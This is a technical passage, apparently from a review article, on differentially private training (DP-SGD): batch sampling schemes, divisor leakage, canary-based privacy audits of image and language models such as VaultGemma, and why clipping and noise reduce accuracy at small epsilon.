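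One remedy is to use Poisson sampling but force every batch to the same size. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, set a maximum batch size, drop random examples from any batch that exceeds it, and fill smaller batches with dummy examples that have no weight. Dropping examples slightly changes the mechanism, so they add an allowance to δ of

T × (1 + e^ε) × (probability that a batch is too large)

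They tested this by training models on 46 million online advertising records to predict clicks. Models trained with the two sampling methods performed about equally well at the same σ. But at small ε, shuffling needs a larger σ to give the same guarantee, and models trained with shuffling performed worse. At large ε, they performed slightly better.

VaultGemma also used truncated Poisson sampling. The team's computers could process 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 sequences per step, which is presumably the maximum batch size. That is almost nine standard deviations above the average batch of 517,989, so the probability of a batch exceeding the maximum is about 10⁻¹⁸ per step. Over the whole run, the allowance for truncation is less than 1% of δ.

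In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024), Chua, Ghazi and colleagues propose placing each example in one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the others. Each example is used exactly once per pass, as with shuffling, but batch sizes vary as they do under Poisson sampling, so the other examples' placements don't reveal which batch contains yours. In practical settings, they found privacy guarantees similar to or better than those of Poisson sampling, and models about as accurate as with shuffling at the same σ. They compute δ by simulation, but researchers have since developed faster numerical accountants for this kind of sampling.

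All these guarantees also assume that the attacker never learns the size of a batch. In *Counting on Dummies*, Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026) point out that this assumption often fails when many devices send their contributions to a server, because the server can count the messages. They propose adding a random number of dummy examples to each batch, so that a missing person looks like one dummy fewer or more. The dummies also solve a problem with truncation. When a batch is full, removing your record normally lets someone else's take its place, which can change the sum by two gradients instead of one. With dummies, the batches with and without your record differ in only one entry. In their tests, the dummies weakened the privacy guarantee by less than 1% once their average number equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, for example 100 dummies for a batch of 10,000.

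### Does dividing by the batch size weaken the guarantee?

The standard analysis covers the noisy sum of the gradients, but DP-SGD then divides this sum by the expected batch size B. Dividing by a fixed number is post-processing and doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But B is the sampling rate q times the dataset size N, so if q is fixed, adding your record changes B slightly. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that the output can then reveal more than the standard analysis allows.

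The size of the noise leaks the number of records. Suppose a dataset has either four or five records and every step uses all of them. Dividing by the number of records gives the noise a standard deviation of σC/4 or σC/5. A model with 20,000 parameters gives an attacker 20,000 draws of this noise in each step, enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 0.5%. The attacker can then easily tell the two cases apart, however large σ is. More parameters make the estimate more precise, so the protection weakens as models grow.

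Wang and colleagues audited one training step of four published methods, using neighbouring datasets of four and five images and 10,000 trials per result. The measured leakage exceeded the claimed guarantee in every case. One method's code divides by the actual number of examples in each batch instead of the expected number. The other three rely on Opacus, whose rule for this division has changed over time. For these, they used version 0.15, which matches the methods' published descriptions, rather than the versions the original developers used.

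The evidence is weaker for realistic datasets because the audits are too slow to run on large ones. Wang and colleagues instead calculated theoretical limits on the guarantee they could prove. For 60,000 images, these limits were noticeably worse than the standard guarantee for the three methods that divide by the expected batch size, and close to it for the fourth. They acknowledge that a weaker provable guarantee shows only a potential violation, unless every step uses the whole dataset. They add that an error in the analysis of one step does not by itself prove that the total for a whole run is wrong.

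The size of this effect can be estimated roughly from the number of records N, the number of parameters d and the number of training steps T. The standard deviation of the noise differs by a fraction 1/N between neighbouring datasets, and at each step an attacker can estimate that standard deviation with a relative error of about 1/√(2d). Over T steps, this gives the attacker an advantage equivalent to a μ of about √(2dT)/N. For a model with 1.5 million parameters trained on 60,000 images for 200 steps, μ is about 0.4, which at δ = 10⁻⁵ is an ε between 1 and 2. For VaultGemma, μ would be about 0.001, because the dataset is so large.

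Opacus has a more serious version of the problem. Since version 1.0, it has rounded q × N down to a whole number before dividing. For most dataset sizes, adding one record leaves the rounded number unchanged, and the standard guarantee holds. But with q = 0.005, the rounded number changes for one size in 200, and a differential privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Going from 140,199 to 140,200 records, for example, changes the divisor from 700 to 701, a difference of one in 700 instead of the one in 140,000 it would be without rounding. By the same estimate, a model with only 26,010 parameters would then have a μ of about 4.6 after 200 steps.

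Nobody seems to have published a reply to Wang and colleagues, but earlier papers contain much of the answer. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, Chua and colleagues say that the divisor must be a fixed value, not the actual batch size. Pillutla and colleagues explain that zero-out neighbours are the same size, so a developer can publish N without violating the guarantee. Dividing by q × N is then post-processing, and Wang and colleagues agree that the standard analysis holds when both datasets have the same divisor. VaultGemma's guarantee uses zero-out neighbours, so the objection does not apply to its reported ε. Under the add-or-remove rule, a developer can avoid the problem by choosing a divisor that doesn't depend on the exact number of records.

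## How close is epsilon to the leakage that attacks measure?

A privacy accountant calculates the most that a training run could leak about one record. The real leakage may be smaller, because the calculation assumes the worst possible record and an attacker who sees every noisy gradient. A privacy auditor attacks the training procedure, measures how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow that success rate. The procedure's true ε lies between this lower bound and the accountant's upper bound. If the lower bound is above the stated ε, the code or the privacy analysis contains a mistake. Wang and colleagues used this check to test the rules for dividing by the batch size.

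### From attack results to a lower bound

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) compares an audit to a randomised drug trial. The auditor makes a canary, a record designed to be easy to detect, and decides at random whether to plant it in the training data. After training, the auditor uses a membership inference attack to guess whether the canary was there. For an image classifier, the canary might be a picture with the wrong label. The auditor guesses that it was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off, because a model that never trained on the picture would be unlikely to give it that label.

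Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on any test's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The matching inequality for missed members gives a second lower bound on epsilon, ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)), and the auditor can use the larger of the two.

Suppose an auditor trains 400 models with δ = 10⁻⁵, half of them on data that includes the canary. The attack flags the canary in 60 of the 200 models trained on it and in 4 of the other 200. The measured true positive rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 2%, so the formula gives ln 15, or about 2.7. Another 400 models would give somewhat different rates, so auditors usually compute Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are ranges of true rates reasonably compatible with an observed count. With 95% confidence that both limits hold, the true positive rate is at least 23.7% and the false positive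 rate is at most 5.04%. The audit therefore certifies an ε of at least ln(23.7/5.04), or about 1.5.

The number of models limits what an audit can certify, however good the attack is. Even if the attack made no mistakes on these 400 models, its true false positive rate could be as high as 1.8%, so the lower bound on ε would be only 4.0. To certify a lower bound of 8, a perfect attack would need about 22,000 models.

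Many auditors get around this by assuming that the trade-off curve is Gaussian. They calculate μ from the two rates and convert it to ε. In the example, the cautious rates of 23.7% and 5.04% give a μ of 0.93, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.0, compared with a bound of 1.5 from the same 400 models without the assumption. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, warn that this shortcut can inflate the result and sometimes has no formal justification. They say the same of testing many cut-offs and keeping the best result without correcting for the number of tries. Several audits that came close to the proven ε used both shortcuts.

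### Auditing with access to every step

Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea began this line of work on DP-SGD in 2020 by planting records designed to distort the model. In 2021, Milad Nasr and colleagues let the auditor see every noisy gradient and insert gradient canaries, made-up gradients that need not come from any real record. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) describes how the lower bounds on ε rose as canaries became stronger. With the strongest canaries, they nearly matched the accountant's ε, so for an attacker with this much access the standard analysis can overstate the leakage only slightly.

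These audits needed hundreds or thousands of training runs. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski reduced this to one run by planting many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses which canaries were included. The auditor can abstain on canaries whose scores are unclear. If δ is 0, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), regardless of the other coin flips. Ninety correct guesses out of 100 then imply an ε of at least 1.6 with 95% confidence, and 100 correct guesses imply at least 3.5. A positive δ lowers these figures slightly.

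Turning each score into a yes-or-no guess throws away information. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. Each canary is a made-up gradient of length C that points along a single parameter. The auditor adds up that parameter's entries in the noisy gradients from every step of the run. In one of the paper's settings, with 2,500 steps, a sampling rate of 8.19% and a σ of 2.62, a planted canary adds C to the sum of gradients in each of about 205 steps. The noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 131C, so the totals with and without the canary follow two nearly normal distributions about 1.56 standard deviations apart. The auditor estimates the mean and spread of both, and reports the smallest ε compatible with these estimates at 95% confidence.

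Agrawal and colleagues audited a network trained with a theoretical ε of 8 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Their method certified an ε of about 6.7 from a single run with 5,000 canaries. From the same kind of run, the method of Steinke and colleagues certified 3.3. A 2025 method by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues certified 4.7. In that method, the auditor picks the planted canary out of a pair, and the calculation uses the whole trade-off curve. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy of about 70% by only about one percentage point.

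A higher lower bound also makes mistakes easier to catch. Agrawal and colleagues introduced three errors into training runs that would still have carried a stated ε of 8:

| Error | Actual ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise scaled for half the clipping norm | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as the accountant assumed | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
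| Twice the sampling rate the accountant assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit exposes an error only if its lower bound on ε is above 8. The new method exposed all three errors, the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues exposed two, and that of Steinke and colleagues exposed none. An audit can therefore find nothing wrong with a run whose actual ε is nearly three times the stated value.

Unlike the two older methods, the new one assumes that the scores are nearly normal and that the real training data contributes nothing along the canaries' parameters. Agrawal and colleagues compared their scores with 500 simulations that contained no real data, and found a close match except in the extreme tails, where they had few samples. All three results concern made-up gradients, so the 6.7 doesn't mean that an ordinary photograph in the dataset leaked that much.

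### Auditing the finished model

Outsiders normally see only the finished model, and a real person's record produces whatever gradient the network computes for it. Auditors call an audit white-box if they can see the internal state of training, and black-box if they see only the final model or its answers. Modi and colleagues point out that researchers use these terms inconsistently, so they instead state separately whether the auditor sees the intermediate models and whether the canaries are real inputs or made-up gradients.

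Black-box audits give much smaller lower bounds. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, 2025) audited the same type of network as Agrawal and colleagues, also on CIFAR-10 with a theoretical ε of 8. They planted images, called canaries, and looked only at the final model. To improve the canaries, they trained a small network without noise on a random half of them and calculated how each pixel affected the final losses. They then adjusted the pixels to lower the loss on the canaries used in training and raise it on the others. After repeating this many times, they used the resulting images to audit larger, privately trained networks.

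| Method for calculating ε | White-box, made-up gradients | Black-box, ordinary images | Black-box, optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinke and colleagues | 3.3 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | 4.7 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

The white-box figures come from Agrawal and colleagues, who used five times as many canaries, but the extra canaries cannot explain a gap this large. Audits found more leakage when the network was pretrained on public images and then fine-tuned privately. In that setting, the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues gave a bound of 1.21 with optimised canaries and 0.69 with ordinary images. At a theoretical ε of 1, noise largely hid the signal, and the optimised canaries no longer did consistently better.

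Hiding the intermediate steps probably reduces leakage, but these low figures also reflect weak attacks. Images chosen to produce the largest possible gradients, as a reviewer suggested, did better on CIFAR-10 than the optimised canaries. In 2024, Muthu Selva Annamalai and Emiliano De Cristofaro obtained nearly tight bounds with planted images and access only to the final model, by starting training from parameters chosen to make the canary as visible as possible. Leakage can therefore come close to the proven limit even when an attacker sees only the final model, although a developer would not normally choose such a starting point.

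### Language models

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that language-model developers underestimate memorisation because the canaries they plant are random tokens, which are not the easiest text to memorise. Their own canaries are ordinary text followed by one highly unexpected token, such as the rarest one in the dataset. They fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model without differential privacy, then attacked it by comparing its loss with a cut-off. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack found 49.6% of the new canaries and 4.2% of the random-token canaries.

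For a model fine-tuned with a theoretical ε of 4, Panda and colleagues certified an ε of about 1. They describe this as the first non-trivial audit of language-model training in which the attacker cannot train comparison models, insert made-up gradients or see the model at every step. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) had already audited a privately fine-tuned language model, Gemma 2. Its canaries were tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. The paper also proposes a heuristic for predicting the results of audits of the final model, and the predictions held up about as well for text as for images.

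A canary can also be too strange for a model to learn, especially with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write canaries in the style of the private data, using a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. The best canaries were stranger when there were more trainable parameters. Because these canaries contain no private data, an auditor can read them and plant several copies without exposing anybody.

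Mitchell and colleagues also audited synthetic text, which companies may release instead of the model that wrote it. They fine-tuned a second model on the synthetic text and tested that model for the original canaries. This method detected small shifts in the text that a search for copied phrases would miss, and it still allowed strong membership inference. Most of their experiments used models trained without differential privacy, so the results show how much an unprotected model can leak rather than how tight a given ε is.

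Planting canaries requires the developer's cooperation. Cebere and colleagues propose a method for outsiders that uses records known to be in the training data and records known to be absent, such as Wikipedia articles written before and after the training date. Differences between the two groups can look like leakage. If the known members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, a test can separate them by vocabulary, even if the model ignores its training data. A naive audit would then report a positive ε when the true value is 0.

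To correct for this, Cebere and colleagues estimate how well the text or image predicts membership without the model, and discount the attack's success accordingly. They obtained useful lower bounds for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model. The correction depends on a good estimate of the differences between the groups, and the audit loses power if the groups hardly overlap.

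### A filter that hides canaries

Modi and colleagues tried to lower the ε that audits measure without changing the proven ε or losing much accuracy. After each pass over the data, their version of DP-SGD drops from each category the records whose gradients have the largest single entry. On CIFAR-10 it dropped five images per category after each pass, which added up to a tenth of the dataset by the end.

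Dropping records this way doesn't weaken the proof, because each record's score depends only on that record and the current noisy model. Suppose the filter drops the top five records in your category. If yours is not among them, the remaining datasets with and without you still differ only by your record. If yours is among them, then without you the filter would drop the sixth-ranked record instead, so the remaining datasets differ only by that record. In both cases they are neighbouring datasets, so the ordinary analysis of the next step applies.

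At a proven ε of 10, the audits of image classifiers changed as follows:

| Canary | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | MNIST (handwritten digits), no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image with the wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

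Each audit used 400 models, the Gaussian assumption and an uncorrected search for the best cut-off. The last two tend to raise the audited ε, which makes the filter look worse. In another 25 tests with simpler canaries, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in all but one, where it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. The audited ε rose slightly in three of those tests, which Modi and colleagues think may be due to sampling error.

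Modi and colleagues suggest that the results are near zero either because the filtered procedure leaks less than the proven bound or because current audits cannot detect what it leaks.

Several results suggest that the filter reduces leakage. Once the filter has dropped a canary, later steps never use it, so the model has less chance to memorise it. Modi and colleagues tried to design a canary that would escape the filter, but on average the filter caught each version within the first 17 of 100 passes. In training without noise, they also tried an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels. This attack finds 28.5% of canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1% against HAMP, an earlier defence that disguises the model's confidence. Against the filter it found 0.95%, so the filter does more than hide a signal that the model still contains.

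The filter doesn't always reduce the measured leakage, and it can increase it. When Modi and colleagues inserted 500 copies of a made-up gradient just below the filter's threshold, the audited ε was 27 both with and without the filter. This figure covers all 500 copies together, so it doesn't contradict a limit of 10 for one record. In another attack, two groups of made-up gradients cancelled each other out in ordinary training. The filter removed one group and exposed the other, whose audited ε rose from 4.4 to 27. Attempts to reproduce the cancelling attack with real inputs failed, because the gradients of real inputs change unpredictably during training.

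The proof covers an attacker who can insert any gradient and see every step, and against this attacker the true ε is probably still close to the proven one. The filter ranks records by the largest entry in their gradients. A made-up gradient of length C, spread evenly over a million parameters, has no entry larger than C/1000 and would probably escape the filter. An auditor who sees every noisy gradient could detect it about as easily as the canaries of Agrawal and colleagues. The evidence that the filter protects unusual records is much better for an outsider who sees only the final model. But a lower bound of zero doesn't limit what a future attack could find, and the records that the filter keeps are still used in training. Modi and colleagues tested some of these records and found them less exposed than a canary is under ordinary DP-SGD.

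### Models with the same epsilon can memorise different amounts

Two models can have the same ε and memorise very different amounts of their data. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting σ each time to reach the same ε. They kept only models with at least 90% of the largest improvement on held-out text. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on profiles of invented authors and asked it which genre each author wrote in. At ε = 8, some versions gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, and others got very few right.

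The differences were larger for bigger models, larger datasets and higher ε. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were each associated with more memorisation, and these settings often make a model more accurate too. The learning rate does not affect ε. A developer who tests one model at ε = 8 and finds little memorisation therefore cannot assume that another model will memorise as little, even at a smaller ε.

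These results don't contradict the guarantee, because ε = 8 permits almost any amount of memorisation. The guarantee also applies to each training example separately, and the data included four paraphrased versions of each profile, so the guarantee for all the data about one author was much weaker. Hu and colleagues shuffled their data but calculated ε for random sampling, so the real ε may have been higher than 8.

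In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that leakage at the same ε also depends on how similar the private data are to the model's original training data. They adapted a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to several datasets and ran membership inference attacks. At ε = 8, their strongest attack had an average AUC of 0.78 on data similar to the original training data and 0.73 on dissimilar data. The adaptation method also mattered. On dissimilar data, the average AUC was 0.64 with LoRA and 0.87 when they trained only the model's last layer, but LoRA had no such advantage on similar data.

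The figures from this attack are hard to interpret. At ε = 0.1, if chance alone decides which texts are members, a valid guarantee limits the AUC to about 0.55. Marek and colleagues report an average of 0.64 for similar data, and 0.80 when they adapted the whole model to computer code. If the guarantee holds, the private model alone cannot have leaked this much. The attack compares it with a second model trained on a different part of the same data, which may have revealed some of the members. Differences between the member and non-member texts or a fault in the private training could also explain the excess. A weaker attack that compared the private model only with the public, unadapted model had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.52 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8, its average AUC was 0.55 on similar data and 0.51 on dissimilar data. This supports the finding that similar data leaks more, but suggests a much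 smaller effect.

Google's team tested whether *VaultGemma*, which has an ε of at most 2 for each 1,024-token sequence, would reproduce its training data. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as approximately memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, while every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, showed some.

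Zero matches in a million attempts suggests that the rate for such passages is below about three in a million. For a sequence that appeared only once, this result is already expected under the guarantee, because including the sequence can raise the probability of any particular continuation by a factor of at most about 7.4, plus a negligible δ, and long distinctive passages are extremely improbable to begin with. The test is more informative about repeated text, since the guarantee is weaker for documents that appeared more than once in the training data, and some appeared up to seven times. But VaultGemma is less capable than its non-private counterparts, which by itself makes it less likely to complete a passage correctly. Extraction is also much harder than membership inference, so the absence of verbatim copies doesn't show how close the model's actual leakage comes to an ε of 2.

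## Why does accuracy fall as epsilon shrinks?

A smaller ε requires more noise, and noise is the main reason private models are less accurate. Clipping also distorts the gradients, and harder clipping usually works better when there is more noise. Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so a developer with a small ε has to choose between taking more steps and adding less noise to each one.

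### Noise in every parameter

The noise in each entry of the averaged gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B. The gradient has one entry for each of the d parameters, so the length of the noise vector is about σC√d/B. Before noise is added, the averaged gradient has length at most C, because each gradient in the average is clipped to at most that length.

*VaultGemma* has about a billion parameters, so √d is about 31,600. With its σ of 0.614 and average batch of 517,989 sequences, the noise is about 0.04C long. With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, the noise would be about 19C long, at least about 19 times as long as the averaged gradient.

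This comparison holds σ fixed to isolate the effect of batch size, so ε varies. Smaller batches use each sequence less often and so need a smaller σ for the same guarantee. By a rough estimate, 100,000 steps with a batch of 1,024 would need a σ of just under 0.4 to match VaultGemma's ε and δ. The noise would still be more than ten times as long as C.

Zhang (2026) points out in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* that adding parameters makes the noise vector longer without changing ε. A model with four times as many parameters gets a noise vector twice as long.

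Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?*, measured the privacy noise in an image classifier with 2 million parameters and a language model with 30 million, both trained at ε = 8. At every batch size, the noise was ten to a hundred times larger than a standard bound on the random variation between batches. Private training worked best with batches 15 to 300 times as large as ordinary training needed, roughly the size at which the length of the noise vector equaled the clipping threshold C.

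### Why noise longer than the gradient doesn't stop learning

Noise in a billion dimensions is almost entirely at right angles to the gradient. In the example with a batch of 1,024, the noise has a length of 19C, but only about 0.0006C of it lies along any one direction, including the gradient's. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss, while one at right angles to it leaves the loss almost unchanged and does harm only because the loss curves upwards.

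The harm from curvature grows with the square of the learning rate η, while the progress grows in proportion to η. If the averaged gradient is g, the noise is z and the curvature is at most L in every direction, one step changes the loss on average by at most

−η‖g‖² + ½Lη²(‖g‖² + ‖z‖²)

where ‖g‖ and ‖z‖ are the lengths. A small enough η makes this negative however long the noise is. With the best η, the guaranteed progress per step is the progress without noise divided by 1 + ‖z‖²/‖g‖². If the noise is 19 times as long as the gradient, training still works but is about 360 times slower. Averaging gives the same number. If the gradient stayed the same for 360 steps, it would add up to 360 times its length, while the noise would add up to only 19 times its own length, and the two would be equal.

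Few developers can train for 360 times as many steps, and extra steps also weaken the privacy guarantee. But the estimate is pessimistic, because it assumes the loss curves as strongly in every direction as it does in the most curved one.

In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) consider a network layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, and measure the noise by how much it can change the layer's output for a given input. If the matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of one unit, the total length of the noise is about 1,000 units. But it can change the output for an input of length 1 by at most about 63 units, because the noise is spread evenly over all directions. A single example's gradient has its whole length in one direction, so by this measure the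 noise is about 16 times smaller relative to the gradient than its length suggests. The noise still outweighs the gradient in large models, which Wang, Bu and Zhang consider unavoidable, but they emphasise that such models can still learn useful things.

### When clipping points the wrong way

Clipping can pull training away from the best parameters even without noise. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives an example with one parameter, x, and three data points, −3, −3 and 9. The loss on each point is half its squared distance from x, so the best x is the average of the three points, 1.

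At x = 0, the three gradients are 3, 3 and −9. Their average is −1, and moving against it raises x towards the correct value, 1. With C = 1, the clipped gradients are 1, 1 and −1. Their average is +1/3, so training lowers x instead. It settles at −2.5, where the gradients from the two −3s are 0.5 each and cancel the clipped gradient of −1 from the 9.

A larger C reduces this error. In the example, training settles at −3 + C/2, which reaches the right answer when C is 8. But the noise is proportional to C, so a developer has to balance the two errors. Suppose the noise leaves the final x off by about 0.5C. The best choice is then C = 4, which gives a clipping error of 2 and a noise error of 2. The best C depends on how strong the noise is:

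| Noise in the final x | Best C | Error from clipping | Error from noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25C | 6.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.5C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1C | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

When stronger privacy makes the noise four times as large for a given clipping threshold C, the developer lowers C, and the error from noise ends up no larger than before. Almost all of the added error comes from clipping, so clipping hurts accuracy more at small ε even though the clipping rule doesn't depend on ε. It hurts unusual records most, such as the 9 in this example.

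Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, describe the same dilemma for models with many parameters. They prove that clipping bias, the difference between the average gradient before and after clipping, is at most the average squared length of the gradients divided by the clipping threshold C. Doubling C halves this limit but doubles the noise. In their bound on the error after training, more steps reduce one term and a lower learning rate reduces the noise term, but neither reduces the clipping-bias term.

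### How serious is clipping bias?

DP-SGD often works with a small C, so clipping must not always do as much damage as in the example. Chen and colleagues explain that if the training examples' gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, the average clipped gradient still points broadly in the right direction, even when clipping shortens almost every gradient. The three numbers in the example are not symmetric, since two lie on one side of their average and a distant one lies on the other.

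Clipping can stall training even when the gradients are symmetric around their average. If the two numbers are −3 and 3 and C is 1, the clipped gradients cancel exactly for every x between −2 and 2. Training can stop anywhere in that range, although the best x is 0. The theorem in Chen and colleagues accounts for this by multiplying the guaranteed progress by the probability that an example's gradient is within C/4 of the average. That probability is zero here, so the theorem guarantees no progress.

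Chen and colleagues tested whether real gradients are symmetric by projecting them onto random two-dimensional planes during private training on two datasets. The gradients were lopsided at the start but soon looked symmetric. This is only moderate evidence, because random projections of high-dimensional data tend to look bell-shaped even if the data are not symmetric. They also show that adding noise to each gradient before clipping reduces the bias for any distribution, but makes the gradients more variable.

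Gaponov and colleagues avoid the assumption of symmetry. They prove that the average clipped gradient is the true average gradient multiplied by a positive number λ, plus a remainder that can point elsewhere. The multiplication is harmless, because a higher learning rate can make up for it, and some optimisers ignore the gradient's length anyway. One of these is Muon, which adjusts each layer's update so that it changes the layer about equally in all directions. The length of the remainder is at most

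16λ × min(s, s²/C)

where s measures how far the individual gradients typically are from their average. Early in training, the average gradient may be much larger than s, and clipping then barely changes its direction. Later the average shrinks while the examples still disagree with one another, so the remainder can become as large as the signal.

Clipping can therefore stop training short of the best parameters. In *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues (2025) prove that with a fixed clipping threshold C, training converges only to a region around the optimum, and that developers can balance the size of this region against the privacy noise.

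Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that bias from the shape of the clipping limit causes a small part of the accuracy loss. They clipped less in directions where gradients are usually large, while keeping the total noise the same. This improved accuracy over plain DP-SGD in all nine tests, but by at most 1.3 percentage points, and often by less than the variation between runs. Their method adjusts each parameter separately, so it could not have removed all of the bias.

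### More steps or less noise

For a given ε, more steps require more noise in each step. When σ is large, the total μ of a run is about q√T/σ, so a developer who takes four times as many steps has to double σ to keep μ the same.

With epsilon and delta fixed, taking more steps doesn't improve the overall ratio of gradient to noise. If the gradients at all T steps pointed the same way, their sum would grow in proportion to T. Independent noise adds up in proportion to √T, but the noise scale σ at each step must also grow in proportion to √T, so the total noise grows in proportion to T too. More steps still help because later gradients come from improved parameters. The model can't get far from its starting point in too few steps, but too many make each step so noisy that the learning rate has to be tiny.

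Gaponov and colleagues trained a language model with one pass over about 586,000 sequences at ε = 8. Batches of 32 gave about 18,300 very noisy steps, and batches of 16,384 gave 36 much cleaner ones. The best results came from batches of 1,024 to 4,096, or roughly 570 to 140 steps. Without privacy, batches of 32 to 64 worked best.

When σ is below about 1, extra steps use up much less of the privacy budget. VaultGemma could train for twice as many steps at the same ε and δ if its σ rose from 0.614 to only about 0.62. In this range, training is limited by computing power rather than privacy.

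### Why the loss is smooth in sigma but epsilon is not

The loss of the trained model depends on how much noise there is in each gradient, so a slightly larger σ makes the model slightly worse. But ε depends on the extreme tail of the privacy loss, and the tail changes very quickly when σ is small. The following estimates for VaultGemma keep its batch size, number of steps and δ, and assume 9.5 billion training sequences, which reproduces the reported ε:

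| σ | Approximate ε |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.614 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 |

From the first row to the last, the noise increases by 75% and ε becomes about 12 times smaller, so in this range the guarantee gets much stronger with little loss of accuracy. The loss grows once σ is well above 1, because ε is then roughly proportional to 1/σ, and halving ε requires doubling the noise. With a small dataset, this happens at a much larger ε, because each record has to be used in a larger share of the training steps.

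For this reason, a curve of accuracy against ε from one training set-up is a poor guide to accuracy in another. McKenna and colleagues instead modelled the loss as a function of model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio, then used a privacy accountant to find the ε for any dataset size. Google's team used a modified version of this approach to plan VaultGemma and predicted the final loss to within 1%.

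McKenna and colleagues also found that raising only one of ε, the batch size B or the dataset size brings diminishing returns, while raising them together keeps reducing the noise. With small batches, σ is already close to the lowest value that a reasonable ε allows, so a larger ε barely reduces it and only larger batches help much. With very large batches, σ has to grow in proportion to B, so the noise-batch ratio σ/B stops falling and only a larger ε or more data helps.

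Private training also gains less from added computing power. With 100 million records and an ε of 1, the loss stopped improving beyond about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the amount suited to a model of 114 million parameters, whereas ordinary training keeps improving. Even at an ε of 1,000, which offers no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best balance between model size and amount of training data was closer to that for an ε of 1 than to that for training without privacy.

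### The theoretical cost of each parameter

For convex losses, theory gives the cost of privacy quite precisely. When σ is large, it is about q√T/μ, so the length of the noise in each step, σC√d/B, is about

C√(dT)/(Nμ)

The batch size has dropped out. Ordinary gradient descent starting at a distance R from the best parameters has an error of at most about RC/√T after T steps. For noisy gradients, the length of the noise takes the place of C, which adds an error of about

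RC√d/(Nμ)

Training for more steps reduces the ordinary error but not the error from noise. For a fixed δ, the error from noise is roughly proportional to √d/(εN), where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of training records. Halving ε or quadrupling the number of parameters doubles this error, and doubling the dataset halves it. With a million parameters and 50,000 records, this error is 0.02 for ε = 1 and 0.2 for ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and a factor that depends on δ.

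Bassily and colleagues proved that noisy gradient descent achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, and that no (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm can do better on every problem. The lower bound holds even for simple losses, such as linear ones. One hard case is estimating d unrelated averages from the same N records, because the accuracy that the privacy budget allows must be divided among them.

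Guarantees are weaker for neural networks because their losses aren't convex. Gaponov and colleagues bound the size of the average gradient, which measures how close training is to a point where it would stop. Their bound is proportional to the square root of √d/(εN), as in earlier results for DP-SGD, plus a term for clipping bias. The theorem also requires the noise to be small compared with C, and none of their own runs with Muon met that condition, so it can't explain their results. It shows only that √d/(εN) appears in the bounds for both convex and nonconvex losses.

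### Do most parameters matter?

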